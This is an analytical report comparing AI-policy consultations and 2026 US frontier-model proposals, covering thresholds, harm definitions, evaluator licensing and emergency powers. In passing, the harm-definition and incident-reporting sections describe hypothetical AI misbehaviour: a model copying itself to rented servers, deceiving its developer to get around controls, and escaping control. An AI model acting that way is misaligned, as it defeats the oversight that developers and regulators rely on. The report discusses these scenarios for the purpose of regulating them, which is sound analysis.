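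*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, separates organizations from individuals. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organizations and sorted them into 20 topics. Compared with other organizations, frontier developers concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Industry associations concentrated on infrastructure and deregulation. Advocacy groups wrote more about ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property. IFP describes these differences as moderate. They are also group averages, and the one for frontier developers does not show that Anthropic asked for mandatory testing.

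Two other analyses compared the letters with the Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that identifies groups of words that tend to occur together. It found that individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on life, while other groups wrote mostly about its development. The Plan's topics matched the private sector's concerns much more closely than individuals' concerns. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, examined comments from 755 organizations and found that the Plan took up common requests for AI education, energy for data centers, and cooperation between government and industry. The Plan left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses, which were also common requests.

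The Plan's resemblance to companies' letters doesn't show that the letters influenced it, because the administration may have agreed with the companies from the start. President Trump ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI in January 2025, before anyone could comment. The Plan also gave priority to ideas that few organizations had raised, such as a campaign against "woke AI".

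The wording of a consultation can also influence the answers. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the letters, the White House asked how to sustain America's "AI dominance" and avoid unnecessary burdens. Companies wrote about leadership and burdens. In 2020 the European Commission had listed six mandatory requirements and asked how important each one was, and most businesses called them important. These two results therefore don't show that companies turned against regulation in the five years between them, or that American companies dislike it more than European ones.

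The mix of respondents varies between consultations as much as the questions governments ask. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three consultations on AI. Individuals sent 74% of the comments in an American consultation on open-weight models and 36% of the published comments in an Australian one. In Colombia, academics sent 58% of the 73 responses and civil-society organizations sent only three. Totals over all respondents therefore depend heavily on who heard about a consultation and had time to answer. Averages by type of author avoid part of this problem, but the companies and NGOs that respond may still differ from those that don't.

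### Who brings evidence to regulators

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for regulated companies gaining control over an agency's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. If AI companies did this in public comments, their comments would probably contain more technical evidence than other people's, much of it produced by the companies themselves.

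*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in comments submitted to ten federal agencies. The comments came from 40 dockets, the public files in which agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. From the 13,698 comments, the researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and appended material. A language model then identified the citations in the remaining 2,664 comments. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations that human readers had marked in a test set.

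The table shows how many citations each group included for every one in a business comment of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference from business that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
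| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* | 1.5* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* | 1.6* |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a civil-society comment of the same length contained about nine. Civil-society groups cited every type of source at two to three and a half times the business rate. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses mainly cited websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blogs.

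Businesses also did not stand out for citing themselves. Tran and colleagues had expected them to, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that food companies cited their own evidence more often than other commenters did. In the AI dockets, 56% of 779 commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all the self-citations: thirteen civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. This difference may deserve more research, but the business figure rests on only 117 citations.

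These results are evidence against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with studies, many of them their own. Tran and colleagues point out that the results are also in some tension with companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking". But companies could still have an information advantage that a count of citations would miss.

A company's most useful knowledge is often about its own systems, which it can describe without citing anything. If a developer writes that a proposed test would take six months, the agency may have no other source to check this against. A low citation count could mean that a company has little information, or that it has information nobody else can verify. Comparing comments of equal length also removes any advantage a company gains by writing more. Businesses were the largest group in the sample, with 709 comments,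 so they may have supplied a lot of evidence in total. Firms may also leave legal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at over three times the firms' own rate. Counting the two together as "industry" would narrow the gap in legal citations, but would narrow the gap in research citations only slightly.

Industry can also reach officials through private lobbying, congressional testimony and the press, and Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any citation changed a rule. They describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may acknowledge comments mainly to protect a rule in court.

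Tran and colleagues also go further than their evidence allows when they classify civil-society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before a policymaker, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. They call civil-society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources, but a campaign group can cite fifty studies, court cases and government reports that all support the same ban. The researchers did not record which options a comment endorsed or how it used its citations, so the counts measure how well each group documents its case and are weak evidence of how open-minded it is.

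### An earlier wave: ethics principles

Before there were many AI bills to comment on, companies, governments and NGOs published statements of ethical principles. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) covers 112 of these from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and international bodies wrote 54, NGOs (including universities) 32, and the private sector, mostly companies, 26. Two people coded each document for 25 topics, scoring each topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was discussed in substance.

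Companies, NGOs and governments all emphasized social responsibility, transparency, fairness, privacy and safety. But company documents covered fewer topics overall, averaging 12, compared with 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for governments. Their average score per topic was also lower, at 0.76 against 1.02 for each of the other groups, largely because they left more topics out. The three groups scored about the same on the topics they included.

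Companies wrote more about problems that engineers can claim to fix, such as biased algorithms and a lack of transparency. NGOs wrote more about accountability, misuse and misinformation, and governments about unemployment and economic growth. About three-quarters of company documents came from a single organization or a small closed group, while about three-quarters of government documents involved wider participation. Over half of the government documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, but far fewer company documents did.

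Length explains some of this. Company documents averaged 14 pages, government documents 39 and NGO documents 46. Purpose also matters, because many governments were preparing to legislate, while companies were mostly addressing customers. A short statement of principles for customers would probably omit unemployment even if its author wasn't avoiding the subject. Schiff and colleagues suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that companies may have been promoting self-regulation to avoid public oversight, as the theory of Maxwell and colleagues would predict.

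Companies mentioned at least one subject, human rights, more often than governments did. In a study of 36 documents by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, described in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), 88% of the company texts (seven of eight) referred to human rights, compared with 46% of the government texts (six of 13). A company risks little by mentioning human rights in a voluntary document, since nobody can sue to enforce it. Corrêa and colleagues think many such studies use too few documents, and they assembled 200, though only from texts in six languages.

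### Where counting stops

The counts agree on a few things despite their different methods. Businesses give less weight than NGOs to the harms AI may do to individuals. In the American letters, they largely left out discrimination and redress for injured people. On average, businesses are still far from opposing all rules, at least when asked about specific requirements. The omissions may be the most informative result, because a company that avoids a subject in an open consultation can't be exaggerating its demands on it as a bargaining tactic. But the company may just have chosen to write about something else.

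None of these studies measured what a clause would do if it became law. Suppose one group writes that "an independent auditor shall test each model", and another writes that "an independent auditor of the developer's choice may test each model". A researcher counting topics would probably record one mention of independent audits for each, though the second text requires nothing. Researchers can code far more documents with language models, but this problem remains. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that the scores commercial models give to policies vary with the prompt and the model. Their own method scores how strongly a text emphasizes a goal, such as national security or civil rights, not whether the policy would achieve it.

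Real bills present the same problem. Illinois's SB 315 and the House discussion draft would score the same on outside audits in a count of topics. Workday's bill, which covers software that is a "controlling factor" in hiring, would score the same as a bill that covers any software that is "a factor."

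## Federal frontier-model drafts: who is covered and which harms count

Between June and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of the House of Representatives all proposed ways for the federal government to regulate frontier models. Because the proposals address the same question at about the same time, their clauses can be compared on which developers they would cover and for which dangers.

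OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, after what LawAI, a legal research group, describes as months of intense negotiation. Obernolte had been looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support one. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

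Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) followed on 10 June. Like OpenAI's blueprint, it is a set of recommendations, but it includes figures and definitions. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which develops the discussion draft's provisions on frontier models and leaves out the rest. Politico published Anthropic's own bill on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

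The Center for AI Policy's model bill of April 2024 is at the stricter end of the proposals. It would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most worrying systems, with separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The bill is two years older than the other texts, so comparisons with its figures should make some allowance for the industry's growth since then.

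### Who falls under each text

OpenAI's blueprint gives no figures for deciding who is covered. The other drafts base coverage on the computation used to train a model, and all but the Center for AI Policy's add a test of the developer's size.

| Text | Training computation | Revenue | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy bill, lowest regulated tier | 10^24 or more | No test | No test |
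| Discussion draft, all covered developers | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million last year | No test |
| Discussion draft, large developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million last year | No test |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year from AI, *or* → | More than $1 billion a year |
| FRONTIER Act, all covered developers | More than 10^26 | No test | No test |
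| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million over three years, *and* → | At least $1 billion over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion over three years, *and* → | At least $10 billion over three years |

The FRONTIER Act kept the computing threshold of the discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), and rewrote its financial tests. It dropped the draft's exemption for every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have no such exemption. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, as given in the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The copy of the FRONTIER Act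 on Trahan's website misprints it as "10✖26".

Six invented developers show what these tests do. Each has the same revenue and spending every year for three years.

| Invented developer | Discussion draft | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: 3 × 10^26 operations, $10 billion AI revenue, $8 billion AI spending | Large | Covered | Very large |
| Mid-sized AI company: 2 × 10^26, $1 billion AI revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Large | Covered | Large |
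| Efficient AI company: 5 × 10^25, $2 billion AI revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product: 2 × 10^26, no revenue, $2 billion spending | Exempt | Covered | Lowest tier |
| Retailer: 2 × 10^26, $30 billion revenue but none from AI, $200 million spending | Large | Exempt | Lowest tier |
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26, $20 million revenue, $150 million spending | Exempt | Exempt | Lowest tier |

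Anthropic's framework covers a company that trains its models with less computing power, but neither House text does. That gap could leave out many models, since CSIS counted about five times as many between the two computing thresholds as above the higher one. The framework also covers a laboratory that spends billions before it has anything to sell. The discussion draft counted only revenue, so it would have exempted that laboratory however powerful its models were. The FRONTIER Act puts the laboratory in the lowest tier, where a developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents but doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

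Anthropic's draft counts only revenue from AI, while the House texts count all revenue. Under Anthropic's draft, a rich company from another industry, such as a retailer, could train a frontier model and have no obligations until its AI business or research budget grew.

Legislators loosened the requirements for mid-sized companies between June and July. The discussion draft would have required a mid-sized company to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were adequate. The FRONTIER Act requires this only of very large developers, defined by average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year and average AI spending of about $3.3 billion. A mid-sized company would still need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the new tiers but gives no reason for them. Anthropic's framework would require every covered developer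 to engage an independent evaluator, so on this point it is stricter for mid-sized companies than the FRONTIER Act.

A lower computing threshold could serve Anthropic by burdening rivals that train their models more cheaply. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, makes a version of this argument. It names five companies that would pass the framework's test (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and says they can adapt to the rules at the lowest cost, while latecomers must pay an extremely high price to enter. But a latecomer pays nothing until it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on research. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 4% of revenue or 2% of the research budget for a company at those thresholds. This is a real cost but hardly prohibitive, and a company that mainly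 wanted to keep start-ups out would have had good reason to omit the financial test.

*The need for transparency in frontier AI* (Anthropic) gave annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion, as examples of possible cutoffs. The 2026 framework raises the revenue figure to the $500 million that California had since adopted, although California counts all of a developer's revenue. The increase would exempt companies with AI revenue between the two figures, unless they met the spending test. It is weak evidence that Anthropic changed its mind, because Anthropic had presented the earlier numbers as ones it had discussed internally and had asked start-ups to comment on them.

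OpenAI wrote that a framework should avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups" but did not propose a threshold for coverage. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered". A start-up entering the frontier tier would still have to pay for audits and evaluations, and whether it could afford them depends on where the threshold is set. In its blueprint, OpenAI does tell Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, so a drafter who followed it would probably start from 10^26 operations and $500 million.

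The Center for AI Policy's bill would have regulated all six invented developers. Anyone training a model with 10^24 operations or more would have had to register the training plan in advance and test the model every month. A system at or very near the frontier would have counted as "high-concern" and needed permits, regardless of its developer's revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the bill section by section on thezvi, thought the starting threshold was too low. The bill offered a form of under two pages for specialized systems such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars. So its drafters had noticed the problem of covering too much, and addressed it through exemptions that an official would have to grant.

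Fixed computing thresholds also become outdated. Anthropic notes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capabilities test may eventually make sense. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would stay outside the Act until Congress amended it.

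### Which dangers count

The drafts overlap heavily in whom they cover and which harms they count. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and recursive self-improvement means AI speeds up the development of better AI.

| Text | Dangers listed | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy bill | Capabilities that could pose "major security risks", such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, or full autonomy | No number in the tier definitions |
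| OpenAI's blueprint | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, misalignment, recursive self-improvement | "Severe", undefined |
| Discussion draft | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Anthropic's framework | Biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | "Significant", in line with California's SB 53 |
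| FRONTIER Act | As in the discussion draft, plus help with cyber weapons | Same numbers, in a single incident |
| Anthropic's bill, for blocking a model | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Same numbers, if foreseeable and imminent |

Both companies list AI that automates AI research as a danger, but the House texts leave it out. Anthropic's framework includes it because such AI could amplify the other three dangers. The framework would require developers to test for it and publish an assessment at least every six months. Hashim, who attacks Anthropic's October bill on most other points, considers its provisions on automated research, containment failures and company security improvements over the FRONTIER Act.

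It is hard to tell how much the companies give up by adding this danger. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and that a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone until there is one. On that reasoning, OpenAI gives up little for now by making the offer. Anthropic's version has more substance, because the six-monthly report must describe what a developer's models can do, including any much riskier models it uses only internally.

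The House texts cover more of the other dangers than Anthropic's framework does. The framework's four categories include biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The House texts also cover conduct by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. For example, the theft clause would cover the risk that a model working unsupervised for a customer defrauds a bank of $2 billion. Under Anthropic's framework, someone would first have to argue that the fraud was a cyber operation or a loss of control.

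Legislators' drafts don't always cover more harms than companies' drafts. According to Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz described a bill he was preparing with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as addressing catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If its text matched that description, the bill would cover fewer harms than either company's proposal.

The drafts differ more clearly in a second definition, that of the "critical safety incidents" developers must report. Anthropic's framework counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, while both House texts count any loss of control. If a model copied itself to rented servers, ran there for a weekend and harmed nobody, the House texts would require a report. Anthropic's framework would require one only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe,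 or if the copying counted as theft of its weights. The House texts also count unauthorized access to a model's weights, while Anthropic's framework counts only their theft or malicious alteration. State laws had already taken the narrower approach. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the lack of an actual-harm requirement among the discussion draft's departures from those laws.

The legislators then narrowed some definitions themselves. In the discussion draft, deaths and damage from several events could arguably be added together. The FRONTIER Act restored the state laws' condition that they arise from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack 300 hospitals and did $5 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 300 incidents, each far below the limit. The Act also doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage,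 and it excludes harm from information already public in a similar form. It broadened the list of harms by adding cyber weapons and models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Its phrase about a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model also appears in Anthropic's framework. The framework presents that definition as consistent with existing state law, so the match doesn't show that the sponsors copied from Anthropic.

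None of these texts specifies how probable a catastrophe must be. The House texts and Anthropic's framework use the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which leaves a regulator or a court to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. The House texts also treat precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's framework has no such allowance. One of its options for government review would treat a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" as a violation even if the model were very useful. The company's October bill is less strict, since a court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users.

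OpenAI's "severe risk" is vaguer than any of these phrases. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the blueprint's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term, which OpenAI never defines. Without a definition, it is unclear what OpenAI has agreed to. The institute raises the same worry about "critical safety incident", and points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks that still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

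The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill both use the word "imminent", but its effect may differ between them. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under that wording, the risk has to be present, but the harm can be some way off. The government could therefore act as soon as tests showed that an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous virus, although a court might still read "imminent" in its everyday sense. Under Anthropic's bill, the developer would have a better chance of arguing that no harm was about to occur.

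### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The catastrophe threshold in Anthropic's bill was the number that drew the most public anger in October. The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

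Cimino replied that Anthropic had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". He added that the threshold would not free companies from liability or limit the government's other tools, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the threshold. He is right about its origin, since SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had publicly endorsed, has the same numbers.

The FRONTIER Act, which critics held up as the stronger bill, uses the same numbers, both to define what developers must plan for and to limit the government's emergency power. The numbers are therefore no evidence that a company wrote a weaker rule than legislators did. They may matter more in Anthropic's bill, however, because, as Stanciuc reports, it bars every other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the only federal route for imminent catastrophic risks,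 but does not restrict action on other grounds. If a model threatened 30 lives, officials under the FRONTIER Act could at least look for another law to use.

Copying a number from an existing law doesn't justify it for a new purpose. California's threshold lets developers leave risks below it out of their published plans, but if the same threshold limits a blocking power, the government may be unable to stop those risks. Mowshowitz regards the figures as a compromise from the start between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher. He thinks the complaints that they are too high were just as valid when California adopted them, but that the balance of power has since changed and people can now test the thresholds against real incidents, such as the one at the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

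Huxiu also says that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident has ever reached the threshold. This is weaker evidence against the threshold than it seems, because the bill concerns the risk of such harm, and an incident that hurt nobody could still reveal a model capable of killing thousands. A threshold for catastrophes should also ideally be crossed rarely. The stronger objection is that the threshold excludes smaller harms, however likely they are. A model that was certain to kill 40 people would fall short, while one with a small chance of killing 10,000 might count.

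### Safety as catastrophe

All these federal texts define the danger as a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this the most consequential framing choice in OpenAI's blueprint. It notes that the blueprint omits privacy, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and consumer harm, although these drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on a company that sells AI products. It judges the narrow scope "defensible", because it covers the worst outcomes, but also "convenient", because it shifts the burden from developers to government.

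The defense is partly persuasive. An agency that assesses only a few categories of risk can hire specialists and set priorities, and nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic afterwards as a court can compensate someone refused a loan. But loss of control, like recursive self-improvement, has no accepted measure, so the narrow scope only partly makes the blueprint easier to administer.

The argument from convenience is weaker because companies are not the only ones that narrowed the scope. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for the IAPP, describes the House draft as focused on catastrophic risk, like the state laws before it. The Center for AI Policy, which had no models to sell, also based its tiers on major security risks. Yandle's theory predicts this alliance, so we can't tell from the shared focus whether OpenAI chose it out of conviction or to save money.

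OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what they say about the harms they leave out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI leaves everyday harms to whatever rules survive federal preemption, without saying what those rules are. Anthropic says states should remain free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection, and it published a separate proposal on AI's economic effects alongside its framework.

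The scope of the legislators' drafts also narrowed. The June discussion draft had sections on AI-assisted fraud and the impersonation of federal officials, and would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor". The FRONTIER Act contains none of these provisions.

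## Federal frontier-model drafts: who checks, who can stop a model, who can change the rule

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October bill use the same numbers to define a catastrophe, but they differ greatly on who checks models and who can stop one that could cause a catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the organizations that assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model before a judge reviewed the decision. Under Anthropic's bill, as Hashim describes it, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model.

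### Who may evaluate a developer

| Text | Who decides that an evaluator is qualified | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment of very large developers | The Commerce Department, through a license | The developer, under federal conflict-of-interest rules |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit of large developers | The developer, guided by a general standard of competence | The developer, but not according to the result |
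| Anthropic's June framework | Left open; an agency could license or rate evaluators | Left open; the government or an industry-wide fund could pay |
| Anthropic's October bill | The evaluator itself, which then registers with Commerce | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |

Federal licensing of "independent verification organizations" first appeared in the House discussion draft, which gave the job to the director of a federal AI center, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. An organization can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make, so it has an incentive to report problems. Its reports,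 due at least every six months, go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften them before officials read them.

This part of the bill draws on work from outside the industry. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, developed and promoted the independent verification model and welcomed the bill's introduction.

Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators need only register with Commerce, Stanciuc reports. In a comment that Hashim quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI responded that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". For example, a strict evaluator might take eight weeks for a review and publish every disagreement with the developer, while a lenient one takes two weeks and rarely disagrees. If both are registered, the developer may hire either, and choosing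 the lenient one would save it time and embarrassment. The strict evaluator would then have to relax its standards or lose its customers, even though nobody had acted dishonestly. In his July essay on the discussion draft, Bullock argued that under a system like this, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors.

Anthropic described the same danger in its June framework, calling it "evaluator shopping". It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. That would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer choose any licensed evaluator. The framework also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so that none would depend on a single developer. Independent groups have proposed similar remedies. The Federation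 of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), for example, calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing doesn't extend to the annual audits of large developers, the bill's middle tier. Their auditors need only "demonstrated competence" and must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches". Bullock had criticized almost identical phrases in Illinois's SB 315 as too vague to guarantee a working system. For this tier, the legislators' text has much the same weakness as Anthropic's. The act also makes licensed evaluators almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, so an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model would mainly risk losing its license.

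The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators broader access, while Anthropic's framework would give them more freedom to speak. A licensed evaluator under the Act could demand unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and any other information it reasonably needed. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the latest unredacted risk report, the documents describing each model, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. These evaluators would publish their own reviews, state whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and be free to criticize how the developer behaved during the review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish the evaluator's report after removing trade secrets and other protected material, although the Under Secretary could review a disputed redaction.

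Anthropic's framework would also start sooner, requiring developers to engage an evaluator within six months of enactment. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers up to a year after Commerce licenses the first available evaluator. Licensing may produce better evaluations, but it could leave the largest developers without them for well over a year.

### One dangerous model under each text

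Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a very large developer's new model on 1 March and finds that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The developer believes its safeguards are adequate and plans to release the model on 15 March.

The Center for AI Policy's bill would have blocked this release until the developer got a deployment permit from the bill's new agency, which thezvi's review calls FAISA. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would also require government involvement before release. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

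OpenAI's blueprint sets a deadline for the government instead. Officials would have to evaluate the model but could not block it, and the developer could release it once the deadline had passed. A worrying result might still help officials warn hospitals and laboratories, but the developer would make the decision on 15 March.

The House discussion draft might have led to the same outcome. Bullock points out that it let the government penalize a developer for failing to hire an evaluator or for withholding records. It didn't make clear what would happen if the evaluator found the developer's precautions inadequate.

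Under Anthropic's October bill, the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, so by 4 March. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim explains that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, giving no special weight to either's expert opinion. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. The developer could go ahead if the judge had neither ruled nor granted an interim order by 15 March.

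Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The objection is fair but may overstate the effect. Commerce would have to prove a risk of mass death or enormous damage to bring a case, so the judge would already be aware of that harm. The list of factors could still influence a close case, because a developer can document its lost revenue precisely, while the government can only estimate the chance of a disaster.

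Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have the same 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, this time to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model by a provisional order on 4 March. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger left no time. The developer would have until 14 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

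The provisional order would lapse by 18 April, 45 days after it took effect. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could go to court only once there was a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favors the government.

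Both bills would bring the dispute to a federal court in Washington. Anthropic's bill would let the developer sell the model until the government won, while the FRONTIER Act would let the government keep the model off the market for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

The better arrangement depends on which mistake would be worse. The FRONTIER Act could cost a large developer tens of millions of dollars in delayed sales if the evaluator was wrong about the virus. Anthropic's bill could leave the model in public use during the case even if the evaluator was right, and no later ruling could recall instructions that a user had already copied. The second mistake is much harder to undo, which is a good argument for suspending the model before hearing the case, provided the suspension is short.

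Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the evaluator must refer the matter "for consideration", but the Secretary may do nothing, in which case the developer could release the model on 15 March here too. Bullock noted in July that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Only the texts that require testing or a permit before release avoid relying on an official to intervene.

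### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The legislators' draft, the FRONTIER Act, sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than Anthropic's framework does. Under the Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days. If a developer discovered on 1 March that someone had stolen a model's weights, it would have to tell the government by 4 March under the Act and by 16 March under the framework, which could give the thief twelve more days to use the model before the government knew.

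Anthropic's framework proposed a fifteen-day deadline, the same as the House discussion draft at the time. Legislators shortened theirs between June and July, so the difference reflects their change of mind rather than an attempt by Anthropic to weaken an existing proposal.

The texts also require regular reports even when nothing has gone wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers normally send the Under Secretary a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Anthropic proposes a public report every six months, and says an outsider reading the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. Outside researchers would therefore learn more under Anthropic's framework, but the government would learn more slowly than under the FRONTIER Act.

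Anthropic's framework is clearly stricter about protecting whistleblowers, the employees or contractors who report their own company. It would require anonymous internal channels for raising concerns, including concerns about lawful activities that seriously threaten public safety. It would also ban retaliation against people who report to the authorities in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports.

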